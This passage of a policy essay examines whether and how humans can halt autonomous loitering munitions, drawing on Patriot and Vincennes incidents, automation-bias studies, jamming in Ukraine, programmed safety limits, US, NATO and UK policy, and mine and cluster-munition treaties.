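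Estimates for real systems vary widely. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of a display for supervising civilian inspection drones, estimated a fleet of about ten drones per pilot. It used a simpler version of Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* formula, which is based on a robot's activity time and interaction time. Pilots took about 51 seconds on average to replan a drone's route, which is acceptable for an inspection but would take up nearly the whole dive in case A.

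*GURU* (2026) reports that in field studies for OFFSET, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, one person could supervise 100 robots of different kinds, but the person's measured workload repeatedly passed the threshold for overload. Supervising meant giving the swarm tasks and watching its overall progress, so the same person might not notice a single robot heading for the wrong building.

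In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 drones flying across a map. One drone vanished partway through, and the viewer had to name its colour. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but viewers did worse after a jump of eight. The researchers note that software could often flag a lost drone automatically. Software cannot as easily flag a munition that has selected the wrong target, because software made the selection. A commander who hands an operator a colleague's munitions mid-mission should therefore expect the operator to miss more of these errors.

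### The Patriot crews of 2003

The best-documented failures to stop a highly automated weapon occurred during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked with the system for over 35 years, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. In either mode the operator can abort the missile in flight. An army using the Patriot therefore has the means to stop it, and may have two chances to do so, before launch and in flight.

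On 22 March a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Tornado's flight profile as it began its descent matched the Patriot computer's very broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query to check whether the track was friendly but got no reply, because the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its own crew did not know about.

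The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, as long as the operator has in case A, but they had little chance of noticing the mistake. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had only a relayed radio link to headquarters and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. They also lacked the codes for a second method of identification. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, even if the crew had not worked out what it was.

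According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the American investigation found that the crew had fired in accordance with existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British inquiry counted those rules, along with the firing doctrine and the training, among the causes of the shootdown.

Hawley recounts that after the Tornado was shot down, commanders kept the batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that people could take a second look before anything fired. In early April, electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But because the batteries were still in automatic mode, a missile launched as soon as a launcher was ready. With no ballistic missile to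 intercept, it hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

The Washington Post (2004) reported the military's conclusion that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. Extra supervisors add little protection if they all rely on the same false information.

An Army board judged that there had been enough evidence at the time for the tactical director to terminate the engagement after launch, and recommended a formal reprimand for not doing so. Hawley thought this was hindsight. He believes the crew never knew they were engaging an F/A-18, and points out that they did what the Army had trained them to do. The recommendation still matters for a duty to halt, because the board evidently thought the duty continued while the missile was in the air. On Hawley's account, though, the reprimand would have punished someone for missing an error that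 the system presented as fact.

Hawley counted eleven Patriot engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, nevertheless called the system's performance in missile defence a "substantial success", according to SpaceNews. Both can be true, because a crew that fires early and trusts the battery's computer will intercept more missiles and also hit more friendly aircraft.

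The general who asked Hawley's laboratory for help described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect people to stay alert through long uneventful periods. When something goes wrong, they detect it and take control more slowly than people who have been operating the system themselves. He described these problems in a 1992 paper for the air-defence community, eleven years before the shoot-downs.

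More time does not necessarily help. The USS *Vincennes* fired at the Iranian airliner in 1988 about four minutes after first detecting it. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air-defence systems, describes how the crew came to believe the aircraft was descending towards them when their display showed it climbing. One likely reason is that the system had automatically changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*, had the same radar data and did not fire, because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter.

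### Trusting the machine too much, or too little

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to do nothing because the system has not raised an alarm. Many lawyers expect it to make human supervisors approve the system's decisions without scrutiny, but the latest experiments with military personnel mostly suggest otherwise.

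In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of an AI system for recommending targets and ran two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduced in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong evidence of "algorithmic aversion", a reluctance to rely on the machine. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) says that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy civilian harm. The difference disappeared when the researchers supplied more detailed information. Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limits.

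*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%.

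Those percentages look low partly because they include trials in which the advice was correct. Looking only at trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that cadets followed the advice about 8% of the time and the public about 18%. Both groups kept their own answer despite correct advice in about 45% of all trials, although the researchers could not tell whether participants distrusted the AI or were simply confident in their first answer.

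Other evidence is less favourable. In two UC Merced and Penn State experiments simulating drone operations, the 558 participants were highly susceptible to an AI's influence, even when it warned them of its limitations, the Houston Herald reported. Conditions in war may also differ from those in experiments. According to a reader of Schneier's post, *Black Box Warfare* itself cites reports that Israeli operators approved an AI system's targets in Gaza in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think that the early reporting was probably wrong and that the approvals reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

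These studies do not show that soldiers will reliably stop an autonomous weapon. In the Israeli experiments, participants decided whether to approve a strike, so those who distrusted the machine could prevent the strike by withholding approval. An autonomous munition, however, strikes unless somebody acts, so an operator who distrusts it but hesitates gets the same result as one who trusts it completely. Kahn and colleagues also cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. An operator who is unsure about the radar may therefore find it easier to let the munition continue than to waste it by aborting.

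The West Point experiment did not test this kind of failure. Kahn and colleagues say they could measure only the tendency to follow wrong advice, because participants always received a recommendation before they could correct anything. They also cite a review that found people make more such errors with automation that is constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. If this holds for munitions, each improvement in their reliability will make operators less likely to catch the mistakes that remain.

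The *Vincennes* case shows why simple lessons about trust in automation are inadequate. Kahn and colleagues cite it as an example of too little trust, saying that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. *Meaning-less Human Control* reports that Aegis could not determine aircraft types and left that to human judgement. On either account, the crew disregarded correct information from the machine. Advice to be more sceptical of automation would not have saved the airliner, and advice to trust it more would have made matters worse in the Patriot cases.

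### When jamming cuts the link

Even an alert operator with good judgement needs a working link to stop a weapon. In Ukraine, both sides jam radio signals so heavily that drone pilots routinely lose contact, and both have responded with software that lets a drone finish its attack alone. After Ukrainian drones struck Russian air bases on 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service said that some had lost their signal and used AI to complete the mission along a planned route. The Russian V2U drone reportedly also finds its own targets.

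More commonly, a drone pilot picks out a vehicle on the video and the software locks on to its image. If jamming then cuts the signal, the drone steers itself the rest of the way. Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a person chose the target. But if a civilian bus pulls up beside the vehicle after the signal is lost, the pilot can no more stop the strike than the operator of a fully autonomous munition could.

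These drones were not yet typical in mid-2025. Kahn and colleagues cite Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War, whose report on Russian and Ukrainian efforts is titled *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Still, militaries have clear reasons to want such drones, and development extends beyond that war. *GURU* describes an earlier DARPA programme in which one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, in trials that included flights without communications or satellite navigation.

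Defenders place jammers around the things they want to protect, so a munition is most likely to lose its link as it approaches a target, which is when the operator needs it to halt the weapon. A link that works for 90% of an hour's flight may work only 30% of the time in the last minute, so an army that quotes the average will greatly overstate its ability to intervene. Hills and buildings can also block the signal when the munition flies low during its final dive.

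Jamming often cuts off the video as well as the command channel. The operator then does not see the airport or know that anything is wrong, so a criminal court could not easily punish the operator for failing to stop the weapon. The munition then follows whatever response its designers programmed for a lost link.

Both armies in Ukraine fly some drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries video and commands and cannot be jammed. The fibre can snag or break, and it limits the drone's range, so it would not suit a munition that has to circle over a large area for an hour. But where a fibre-controlled drone would be adequate, an army that chooses a radio-controlled or fully autonomous one instead cannot simply say that jamming made intervention impossible.

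### The human as a fail-safe

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini argue that a human supervisor is worth having despite this record, in a 2019 working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who favour restrictions on these weapons. They hold that people must keep the role of a *fail-safe*, meaning that human control should prevent a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive harm. They derive this role from the duty to obey IHL, and separate it from two other reasons for human control, which are keeping someone accountable and ensuring that a moral agent makes decisions about life and death.

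An imperfect fail-safe is still valuable. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 munitions dive at a civilian object. An operator who stops 64% of them leaves fewer than 4. Under heavy jamming, the operator stops 21%, which leaves about 8. Both arrangements help, but a government that described both as weapons "under human supervision" would be hiding a large difference.

The operator must also have a separate source of information from the one the machine relies on, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistake. The Patriot crew was a poor fail-safe because nearly everything it knew about the Tornado came from the system that had misclassified the aircraft. *Meaning-less Human Control* gives a better example, an infrared camera that the manufacturer Thales added to its Crotale air-defence system. Radar shows the operator that something is flying, while the camera can show whether it is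 a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone. In case A, a map showing the airport would serve the same purpose.

Critics object that the human role is often nominal. *Meaning-less Human Control* reports that many close-in weapons take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it, and questions whether anyone could deliberate and abort in that time. It argues that decades of gradual upgrades have left operators with jobs that are minimal yet very difficult, and that this has shaped what governments consider an acceptable human role. Hawley found that American air-defence systems had long operated under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined. In his experience, officials would say a system met the requirement even if that meant little more than "a warm body" at the control station.

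Human control can also weaken before an operator sits down at the screen. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that when military institutions reward speed and apparent certainty, AI-assisted procedures narrow a commander's choices before the commander realises there is a choice. The United States has accepted part of this criticism. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes its statement to the GGE that an operator who only presses a button reflexively to approve strikes exercises little, if any, judgement.

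Nominal supervision can be worse than none, because it lets an army use a weapon where it would not dare to leave the weapon unsupervised, and it gives the army somebody to blame afterwards. The recommended reprimand for the Patriot's tactical director fits this pattern.

The critics are right about weapons that engage within six seconds. For slower weapons, their evidence shows what human supervision requires, not that it is useless. The operator needs a dive long enough for all four steps, a source of information independent of the weapon's own classification, few enough munitions to supervise, and regular practice at aborting. Hawley takes a similar view. He thinks highly automated air defence is clearly necessary against a mass attack by ballistic missiles, but he wants crews who accept that the system can be wrong and who have trained on difficult cases. For a close-in weapon on a warship,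 the crew makes its useful decisions before an engagement, when it turns automatic mode on and when it turns it off because an airliner is due.

### What is feasible when nobody can stop the weapon

It is no longer practicable to stop a munition that has no abort command once it has begun its dive, or one that has an abort command once it has flown into heavy jamming. The ICRC would therefore also ask whether the attacker could have chosen a weapon that someone could stop.

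The same reasoning applies to the decision to launch, because the army already knows most of the figures in the time calculation: how fast the munition flies, the distance at which it picks out a target, how often the link has failed in that sector, and how many munitions each operator has to watch. If the four steps take longer than the dive, the army knows in advance that nobody will be able to intervene. It should then have to justify the launch on the assumption that every strike will go ahead.

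Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by SIPRI and the ICRC, offer a way to fill the gap. They hold that the user of an autonomous weapon must be reasonably certain of its effects and able to limit them as IHL requires. The user can do this by supervising the weapon and intervening, by restricting its targets, area and time, or by using it only where there are no civilians. In their view, combining these measures can reduce, or at least compensate for, the weapon's unpredictability. An army that gives up intervention therefore has to tighten the other limits. In case A, it could redraw the box so that the airport lies well outside it, or cut the hour to ten minutes.

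If feasibility is judged at launch, an army can still keep some weapons that act too fast for their operators to stop. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the US Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively took the Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to ask permission. No more ballistic missiles came, but if they had, the soldiers whom the batteries were there to protect could have died while the crews waited for approval.

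A loitering munition hunting for radars seldom faces such a deadline. It could circle once more before diving while the operator checks the target, which would usually mean only that the strike comes half a minute later or the radar escapes for now. The lack of a human veto is therefore much easier to excuse on military grounds for a gun that is a ship's last defence than for this munition. Even an army that owns only munitions it cannot recall still decides where to send them.

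## Weapons built to stop themselves

An army that sends out munitions it cannot recall can still program limits into them. These limits work at any speed and without an alert operator. But each one depends on an input that can be wrong, and none tests whether a strike is lawful, which is one reason the ICRC does not consider them sufficient on their own.

### Clocks, boundaries and target lists

A time limit needs only a clock. A munition with a one-hour limit stops searching and ends its mission when the hour is up. This is probably the most dependable limit available, because an enemy cannot jam a clock inside the casing and an ordinary quartz crystal drifts by well under a second in an hour. A munition that takes the time from satellite signals is less secure, because an enemy can forge them. A time limit can also fail if someone sets it carelessly. If a dive takes 60 seconds and the timer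 only prevents the munition from selecting new targets, a dive that begins 30 seconds before the deadline ends 30 seconds after it. To guarantee that nothing explodes after the hour, the timer has to block new dives once 59 minutes have passed.

To enforce a geographic boundary, the software needs the munition's position, which usually comes from satellite navigation. Inertial sensors provide a backup by measuring acceleration and rotation to track movement since launch. The software turns the munition back at the boundary and blocks strikes beyond it. If forged satellite signals place the munition 5 km west of its real position, it can fly 5 km past the eastern edge before the software reacts. Comparing the satellite and inertial positions will expose a sudden jump, but an enemy who shifts the signal gradually may keep the difference within what the software tolerates.

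Inertial sensors have their own error, which grows during the flight. If it could reach 2 km, the munition would have to stay out of the outermost 2 km of the box to be safe, which would shrink the search area from 400 square kilometres to 256. An army that wants to search the whole box will be tempted to drop the margin. The boundary must also apply to the target, because a munition that can pick out a radar from 3 km away may be well inside the box when it starts a dive at a radar outside it.

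A restricted target list limits which stored profiles can trigger a strike. It fails when a harmless object gives the same readings as a military one, as the British Tornado did in 2003, or when the enemy uses decoys. A narrower profile produces fewer wrong strikes but misses more real targets. The army can add a list of forbidden places, such as hospitals and airports, as a check that does not depend on what the target looks like. That list works only if somebody has entered the right place and the munition's position data is accurate, and it cannot protect moving objects such as a bus.

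Capping the number of strikes requires a way to count them. A loitering munition destroys itself with its first strike, so a cap matters mainly for guns, drones that carry several weapons, and groups of munitions. Suppose a commander releases six munitions but wants no more than two strikes. The munitions then have to signal each strike to one another, and the count fails if those signals are jammed. Arming only two of the six avoids this problem. A cap cannot prevent the first mistaken strike, but here it would limit a faulty target profile to two mistaken strikes instead of six.

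### Lost links and forged commands

Designers must also decide what a munition does when it loses contact. It can detect the loss by monitoring a short signal that the ground station repeats every second or so. If the signal stops for longer than a set time, the munition can carry on as before, circle without striking, fly home or end its mission. A munition that waits a minute can complete the 60-second dive in case A before it reacts, while one that reacts after two seconds will break off whenever a hill blocks the signal for that long.

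Cautious settings give the enemy an easy defence. If munitions turn back whenever they lose contact, the enemy can protect each radar by placing a jammer beside it, and the mission will fail even though no munitions are lost. Circling until contact returns is a compromise, but a munition with ten minutes of fuel left cannot wait long.

A stop command creates another weakness, since an enemy who can imitate it can stop every munition in the air. The usual protection is a secret cryptographic key shared by the ground station and the munition. The station uses the key to compute a code for each message, and the munition ignores any message with the wrong code. Each message also needs a number that never repeats, so that the enemy cannot record a real stop command and broadcast it again later. Giving every munition its own key limits the damage if the enemy recovers one and extracts its key,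 and an operator can still send six commands by pressing one button.

It makes sense to design a munition to require stronger proof for a larger box or a new target than for an order to stop, because a forged permission to strike can kill people, while a forged stop command only wastes the munition.

Manufacturers may also be able to switch off weapons they have sold. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary can unilaterally disable an AI system that American forces depend on. This protects the military's control of its weapons, but a supplier who discovers a dangerous fault must then persuade the military to act.

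### Bringing the munition down

A munition that abandons its attack still has to come down. If it is built to self-destruct, it detonates its own warhead, which requires a working fuze and a trigger such as a timer, a low battery or a command. If the fuze fails, a live warhead ends up on the ground. Older treaties on mines and bomblets set reliability standards for this problem.

Even when self-destruction works, fragments, the engine and the battery fall to the ground. If a munition destroys itself while flying level at 50 metres per second and a height of 500 metres, its wreckage takes about ten seconds to fall and lands about 500 metres further on, ignoring air resistance. A munition that blew itself up in the last moments of its dive on the airport could injure the technicians it was about to hit. It should fly to an empty place first, which takes time, fuel and accurate navigation.

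Self-neutralisation makes the warhead inoperable, for example by locking the detonator out of line with the main charge, so the munition hits the ground without exploding. This is safer near people, although several kilograms of metal falling at speed can still kill. The method needs a trigger and a mechanism that moves when it should. Anyone who finds the munition will struggle to tell that it is harmless, so bomb-disposal teams have to treat it as live. The enemy may also recover the explosive.

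Self-deactivation is simpler, because the battery runs down until it can no longer fire the fuze. It is a good backup when other mechanisms fail, but it can take hours or days, so it cannot stop a dive.

### A rule in seven steps

The munition could apply these limits as a single rule before each dive, and repeat it until the last moment at which it can still turn away:

1. If a valid order to stop has arrived, end the mission. If a valid order has changed the limits, use the new ones.
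2. If too little time remains to finish the dive, end the mission.
3. If the munition or the target might be outside the box, allowing for error in the position, do not strike. Return to the box, or end the mission if the position is unknown.
4. If the target does not match the list, or stands in a forbidden place, do not strike. Keep searching.
5. If the permitted number of strikes has been used up, end the mission.
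6. If the ground station's signal has been missing for more than five seconds, do not strike. Circle until it returns or the time runs out.
7. Otherwise, strike.

To end the mission, the munition flies to an empty place the army chose beforehand and neutralises its warhead. The table assumes that the munition's position data is accurate, its link works, the operator does not intervene, and the list of forbidden places omits the airport.

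| Case | Time limit | Boundary | Target list | Strike cap | Link | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: civilian airport radar in the box | Allows | Allows | Allows, wrongly | Allows | Allows | Strikes |
| B: enemy radar outside the box | Allows | Blocks | Allows | Allows | Allows | Does not strike |
| C: neighbouring state's radar | Allows | Blocks | Allows if the profile matches | Allows | Allows | Does not strike |
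| D: enemy radar after a ceasefire | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Strikes, unless an update arrives or the time has run out |

The rule does not stop the strike in Case A because the information it relies on is faulty. If someone had listed the airport as a forbidden place, step 4 would have stopped the strike. Otherwise, an operator has to notice the mistake and send a stop command.

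The boundary stops the munition in cases B and C unless false position signals have given it the wrong location. It works the same way in both cases, although a commander may widen the box only in case B. Designers could account for this difference by storing the national border as a separate boundary that no command from the ground station can move.

In case D, the outcome depends on how much warning the commander gets. The Korean armistice gave both sides twelve hours, so they could have launched munitions with a one-hour limit until an hour before it took effect. If a ceasefire takes effect at once, a munition with the same limit launched ten minutes earlier could still violate it during the next fifty minutes unless an update stops it.

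Step 6 would also protect the ceasefire under jamming, because a munition that receives no signal is not allowed to strike. But it would block every lawful strike in the jammed area too. An army that deletes the step for that reason has only the timer left in case D.

The rule should run on a separate, simpler computer that can block the warhead because, like a stop command, it should not depend on the targeting software.

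### Orders written in advance

Somebody has to choose the settings before launch. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that commanders record these choices in an "advance control directive", which would govern an autonomous system during a set period when people cannot intervene. The proposal is modelled on the advance care directives that patients have used since the 1970s to refuse treatments such as tube feeding in case they later become unable to decide for themselves. A commander would likewise decide without time pressure and with expert advice, and would remain responsible for what the system did.

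Devitt expects commanders to do much more than sign off. They would practise in simulations that slow down very fast systems and speed up very slow ones, so that they could follow each decision. They would have to understand the conditions under which the system halts and be able to reason about probabilities. They would also need all the relevant facts, because a commander whose staff had supplied only some of them could not be fully responsible for the result. The planning would cover what the system must not do as well as what it may do.

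For the radar-hunting munition, a directive of this kind could specify what happens if contact fails near the border or if the satellite and inertial positions disagree. An order to search a box for an hour leaves both questions open. Devitt also wants the agreed terms to be available for legal review after an incident, which would help investigators and let a prosecutor show which dangers the commander had considered.

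Devitt acknowledges a wealth of evidence that advance care directives in medicine fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and nobody can discuss every possibility beforehand. War is at least as unpredictable. Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British. But Devitt argues that machines, unlike people, can be restricted to a few functions and will not revise the limits on what they may do. That is reassuring in case B, but in case D the danger is that the munition follows its instructions.

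The analogy is also weak because patients decide about their own bodies, while a commander's directive puts other people at risk. Devitt considers a version of this objection, that commanders do not endanger themselves, and replies that they risk legal responsibility and lasting moral injury. Those risks may make commanders careful, but the airport's technicians still have no say. Devitt's method for writing directives leaves their legal limits open, so a treaty that relied on it would have to supply them.

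Later work tries to make advance instructions respond to events. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes legal instruments in machine-readable form, which software would check whenever an AI system acted, using the law in force at that moment. The paper includes autonomous weapons in its definition of an AI agent and discusses treating a military mission plan as one of these instruments. In principle, a ceasefire could then withdraw a munition's authority at once, but news of the ceasefire would still have to reach the munition.

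### What American policy requires

The U.S. Department of Defense requires time and area limits that come close to steps 2 and 3. Under its 2023 directive, a weapon that cannot keep to these limits "will terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". A munition without a working link cannot obtain input, so it has to break off the engagement. This covers cases B and C if the munition measures its position accurately. The directive also repeats the Pentagon's AI principle on the ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that show unintended behaviour.

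The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* does not specify what a weapon must do if it loses contact while still inside its limits. Under the first version (2012), semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned craft that lost contact could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. The 2023 text omits that rule and requires neither self-destruction nor self-neutralisation.

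The directive counts jamming, spoofing and decoys as causes of failure, so designers have to prepare for them. But the standard is to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which lets designers accept some risk for effectiveness. Before troops receive a weapon that needs senior review, officials must verify that programmers can correct unintended behaviour quickly. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review if there is an urgent military need. The requirement to stay within time and area limits appears elsewhere in the directive and still applies after a waiver, but no senior official would have confirmed that the weapon met it.

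The directive binds the Pentagon's own personnel, and a defence secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress or any other government. As of March 2026, it had last been updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The June memorandum ordered a new version within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year. In late July, Just Security described the update as still pending, and no published replacement has come to light since.

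The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, but it also tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". That definition could support a duty to monitor a weapon and to keep the means of stopping it. But it does not require correction before impact, so an investigation afterward might qualify. Jack Shanahan, a veteran of Pentagon policy-making, told Breaking Defense that he saw more continuity than change in the memorandum. He thought the deadline was achievable if the rewrite made only modest changes.

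Existing safeguards also need staff to carry them out. The directive requires AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that Congress's auditors found 29 of the plan's 64 tasks incomplete in April 2026. Two months earlier, the office in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

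### NATO, the Political Declaration and Britain

NATO governments adopted principles for the responsible use of military AI in 2021. One of them, governability, closely follows the American principle and calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. In 2023, Devitt described NATO's strategy as the strongest international commitment of its kind, but it is a political commitment and does not legally bind members.

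The United States launched a Political Declaration on military AI and autonomy in 2023, and dozens of governments have endorsed it. The declaration asks states to adopt safeguards against unintended behaviour, such as disengaging or deactivating the system, but it is not legally binding.

Unintended behaviour is a poor trigger for a duty to halt, because it clearly fits only cases B and C. In case A, people could argue about whether a munition with too broad a profile is behaving as intended, and in case D the munition is operating as ordered.

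A 2022 British Ministry of Defence policy statement instead calls for human involvement, suited to the context, in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can supervise the weapon in real time or set its limits beforehand. Britain could therefore regard a munition with no abort command as adequately controlled if its commander had limited it to a small enough area and a short enough time. The statement is government policy and not law, although the ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI is compulsory for its own staff.

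## Older treaties on weapons that escape control

Treaties on older weapons are harder for a government to escape than its own policy on autonomous weapons, which it can rewrite whenever it likes. Since 1907, several of these treaties have required weapons to become harmless once their users lose control of them or no longer need them. One also requires the owner to step in while something is going wrong.

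### Drifting mines and missed torpedoes

A naval contact mine explodes when a ship touches it. Most contact mines hang from an anchor, but some drift freely, and an anchored mine will drift too if its cable breaks. Governments agreed rules for these weapons at The Hague in Hague Convention VIII, formally the *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907). The preamble concedes that they could not ban contact mines and aims to restrict them instead. In the translation that the U.S. State Department published, Article 1 forbids:

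- laying unanchored mines, unless they go dead within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them
- laying anchored mines that do not become harmless as soon as they break loose
- using torpedoes that do not become harmless when they miss

Article 1 requires a mine to become harmless after control over it is lost, but the legal duty applies when the mine is laid. A captain who lays a mine without the required mechanism breaks the rule even if the mine never drifts. If a properly built mine breaks loose and stays live, the article does not oblige anyone to chase it.

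Article 3 adds duties that continue after the mines are laid. The warring states must do their utmost to make anchored mines harmless within a limited time. If they stop watching a minefield, they must tell shipowners and other governments where the danger is, as soon as military needs allow. This is an early version of the duty to watch, with a duty to warn as the fallback.

The convention had little direct effect. Article 7 makes it apply only if every state in the war is a party, and Russia did not sign, which alone kept it from applying in the First World War. States without suitable mines had only to convert their stocks "as soon as possible". *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal history of the treaty, states in its abstract that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since 1907 and does not cover modern influence mines, which react to a passing ship without contact. The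 article also concludes that the convention influenced customary law on sea mines, so the treaty is better evidence that governments accepted the principle than that it worked.

The one-hour allowance would also be far too long for an aircraft. In a current of one metre per second, a loose mine drifts 3.6 km in an hour. A loitering munition flying at 50 metres per second covers 180 km in that time, and would have to become harmless within 72 seconds to travel no farther than the mine.

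### The arithmetic of 10,000 mines

The CCW's revised rules on landmines, *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), replace the earlier standard of "harmless" with numerical limits. They cover internal conflicts as well as wars between states. The strictest rules apply to anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup self-deactivation feature, so that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days.

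For 10,000 activated mines, the limits work out as follows.

| Time since the mines landed | Most that may still work | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before day 30 | 10,000 | 100% |
| Day 30 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Day 120 | 10 | 0.1% |

If 1,000 of 10,000 mines fail to self-destruct, the backup must disable at least 990 of them. It may miss only 1% of those mines, which limits the overall failure rate to 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001. If a better self-destruct mechanism leaves only 200 mines active, the backup may miss 10 of them, or 5%.

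The two mechanisms work best together when they do not fail for the same reason. A battery can help, because a flat one that prevents a mine from destroying itself may also leave the mine unable to fire.

Even when mines meet these figures, people can still step on live ones in the first month, and up to 990 dead mines may still contain explosive after 120 days. The protocol therefore also requires armies to record where they delivered mines, how many, when, and how long the self-destruct timers run. Whoever controls the area after the fighting must clear it.

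An army may lay anti-personnel mines by hand without these mechanisms, but generally only inside a marked area where soldiers keep watch and a fence or other barrier keeps civilians out. In effect, the army must either monitor the mines or use ones that expire by themselves. If an enemy attack forces it to give up the area, it is excused from guarding and clearing the mines, but it must resume these duties if it regains control. Like the plea of *force majeure*, this excuse lasts only as long as the obstacle. A similar rule would suit a munition that jamming has temporarily cut off.

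The protocol is much weaker on scattered anti-vehicle mines. It gives no percentages and requires an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism, with a backup, only "to the extent feasible". The ICRC's proposal for autonomous weapons that users cannot stop follows this clause almost word for word. The proposal improves on the clause by dropping the feasibility exception, but it keeps the word "effective" without limiting how often the mechanism may fail.

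There is less evidence on how well self-destructing mines worked. States could defer the requirements for up to nine years for mines they had already made, and Belarus made a declaration under that clause, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. American forces used about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War, according to the watchdog group POGO, which cites an audit for Congress. If those mines had only just met the later standard, 11,800 could have survived the first 30 days and 118 could still have worked after 120 days. The audit, GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), found that the effect of their use was unknown. The Department of Defense said the draft contained factual inaccuracies.

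Human Rights Watch reported in 1997 that many American commanders and troops also did not trust the technology. Alfred Gray, a former head of the Marine Corps, asked what use it was to scatter mines across ground that his own side would have to cross within a week or a month. His objection would apply even if every timer worked. In 1997 most governments gave up on making anti-personnel mines safer and banned them.

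### The bomblet that was supposed to destroy itself

Ten years later, governments argued about the same kind of technical solution for cluster munitions, which are shells, rockets or bombs that scatter many small explosives called bomblets. Some bomblets always fail to explode and lie on the ground as duds. Several states wanted the new treaty to exempt bomblets that could destroy themselves or that failed less than 1% of the time.

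The Israeli M85 was the obvious test case because users regarded it as the most reliable bomblet of its kind. It has an impact fuze and a delay device meant to detonate the bomblet if the fuze fails. In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) compared trial results with what clearance teams found after wars.

| Where the figure comes from | Share of bomblets that failed |
|---|---|
| Claims by manufacturers and many users | Under 1% |
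| British commanders' assumption, Iraq 2003 | 0.74% |
| Norwegian trial, 2006 | 1.11% |
| Earlier trials of Norwegian and British stocks | 2.04% and 2.3% |
| Rough estimate from duds seen near Basra, 2003 | 4% to 8% |
| Three strike sites in Lebanon, 2006 war | 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2% |

A shell carries 49 bomblets. A dud rate of 1% would leave about one dud for every two shells, while a rate of 10% would leave about five per shell.

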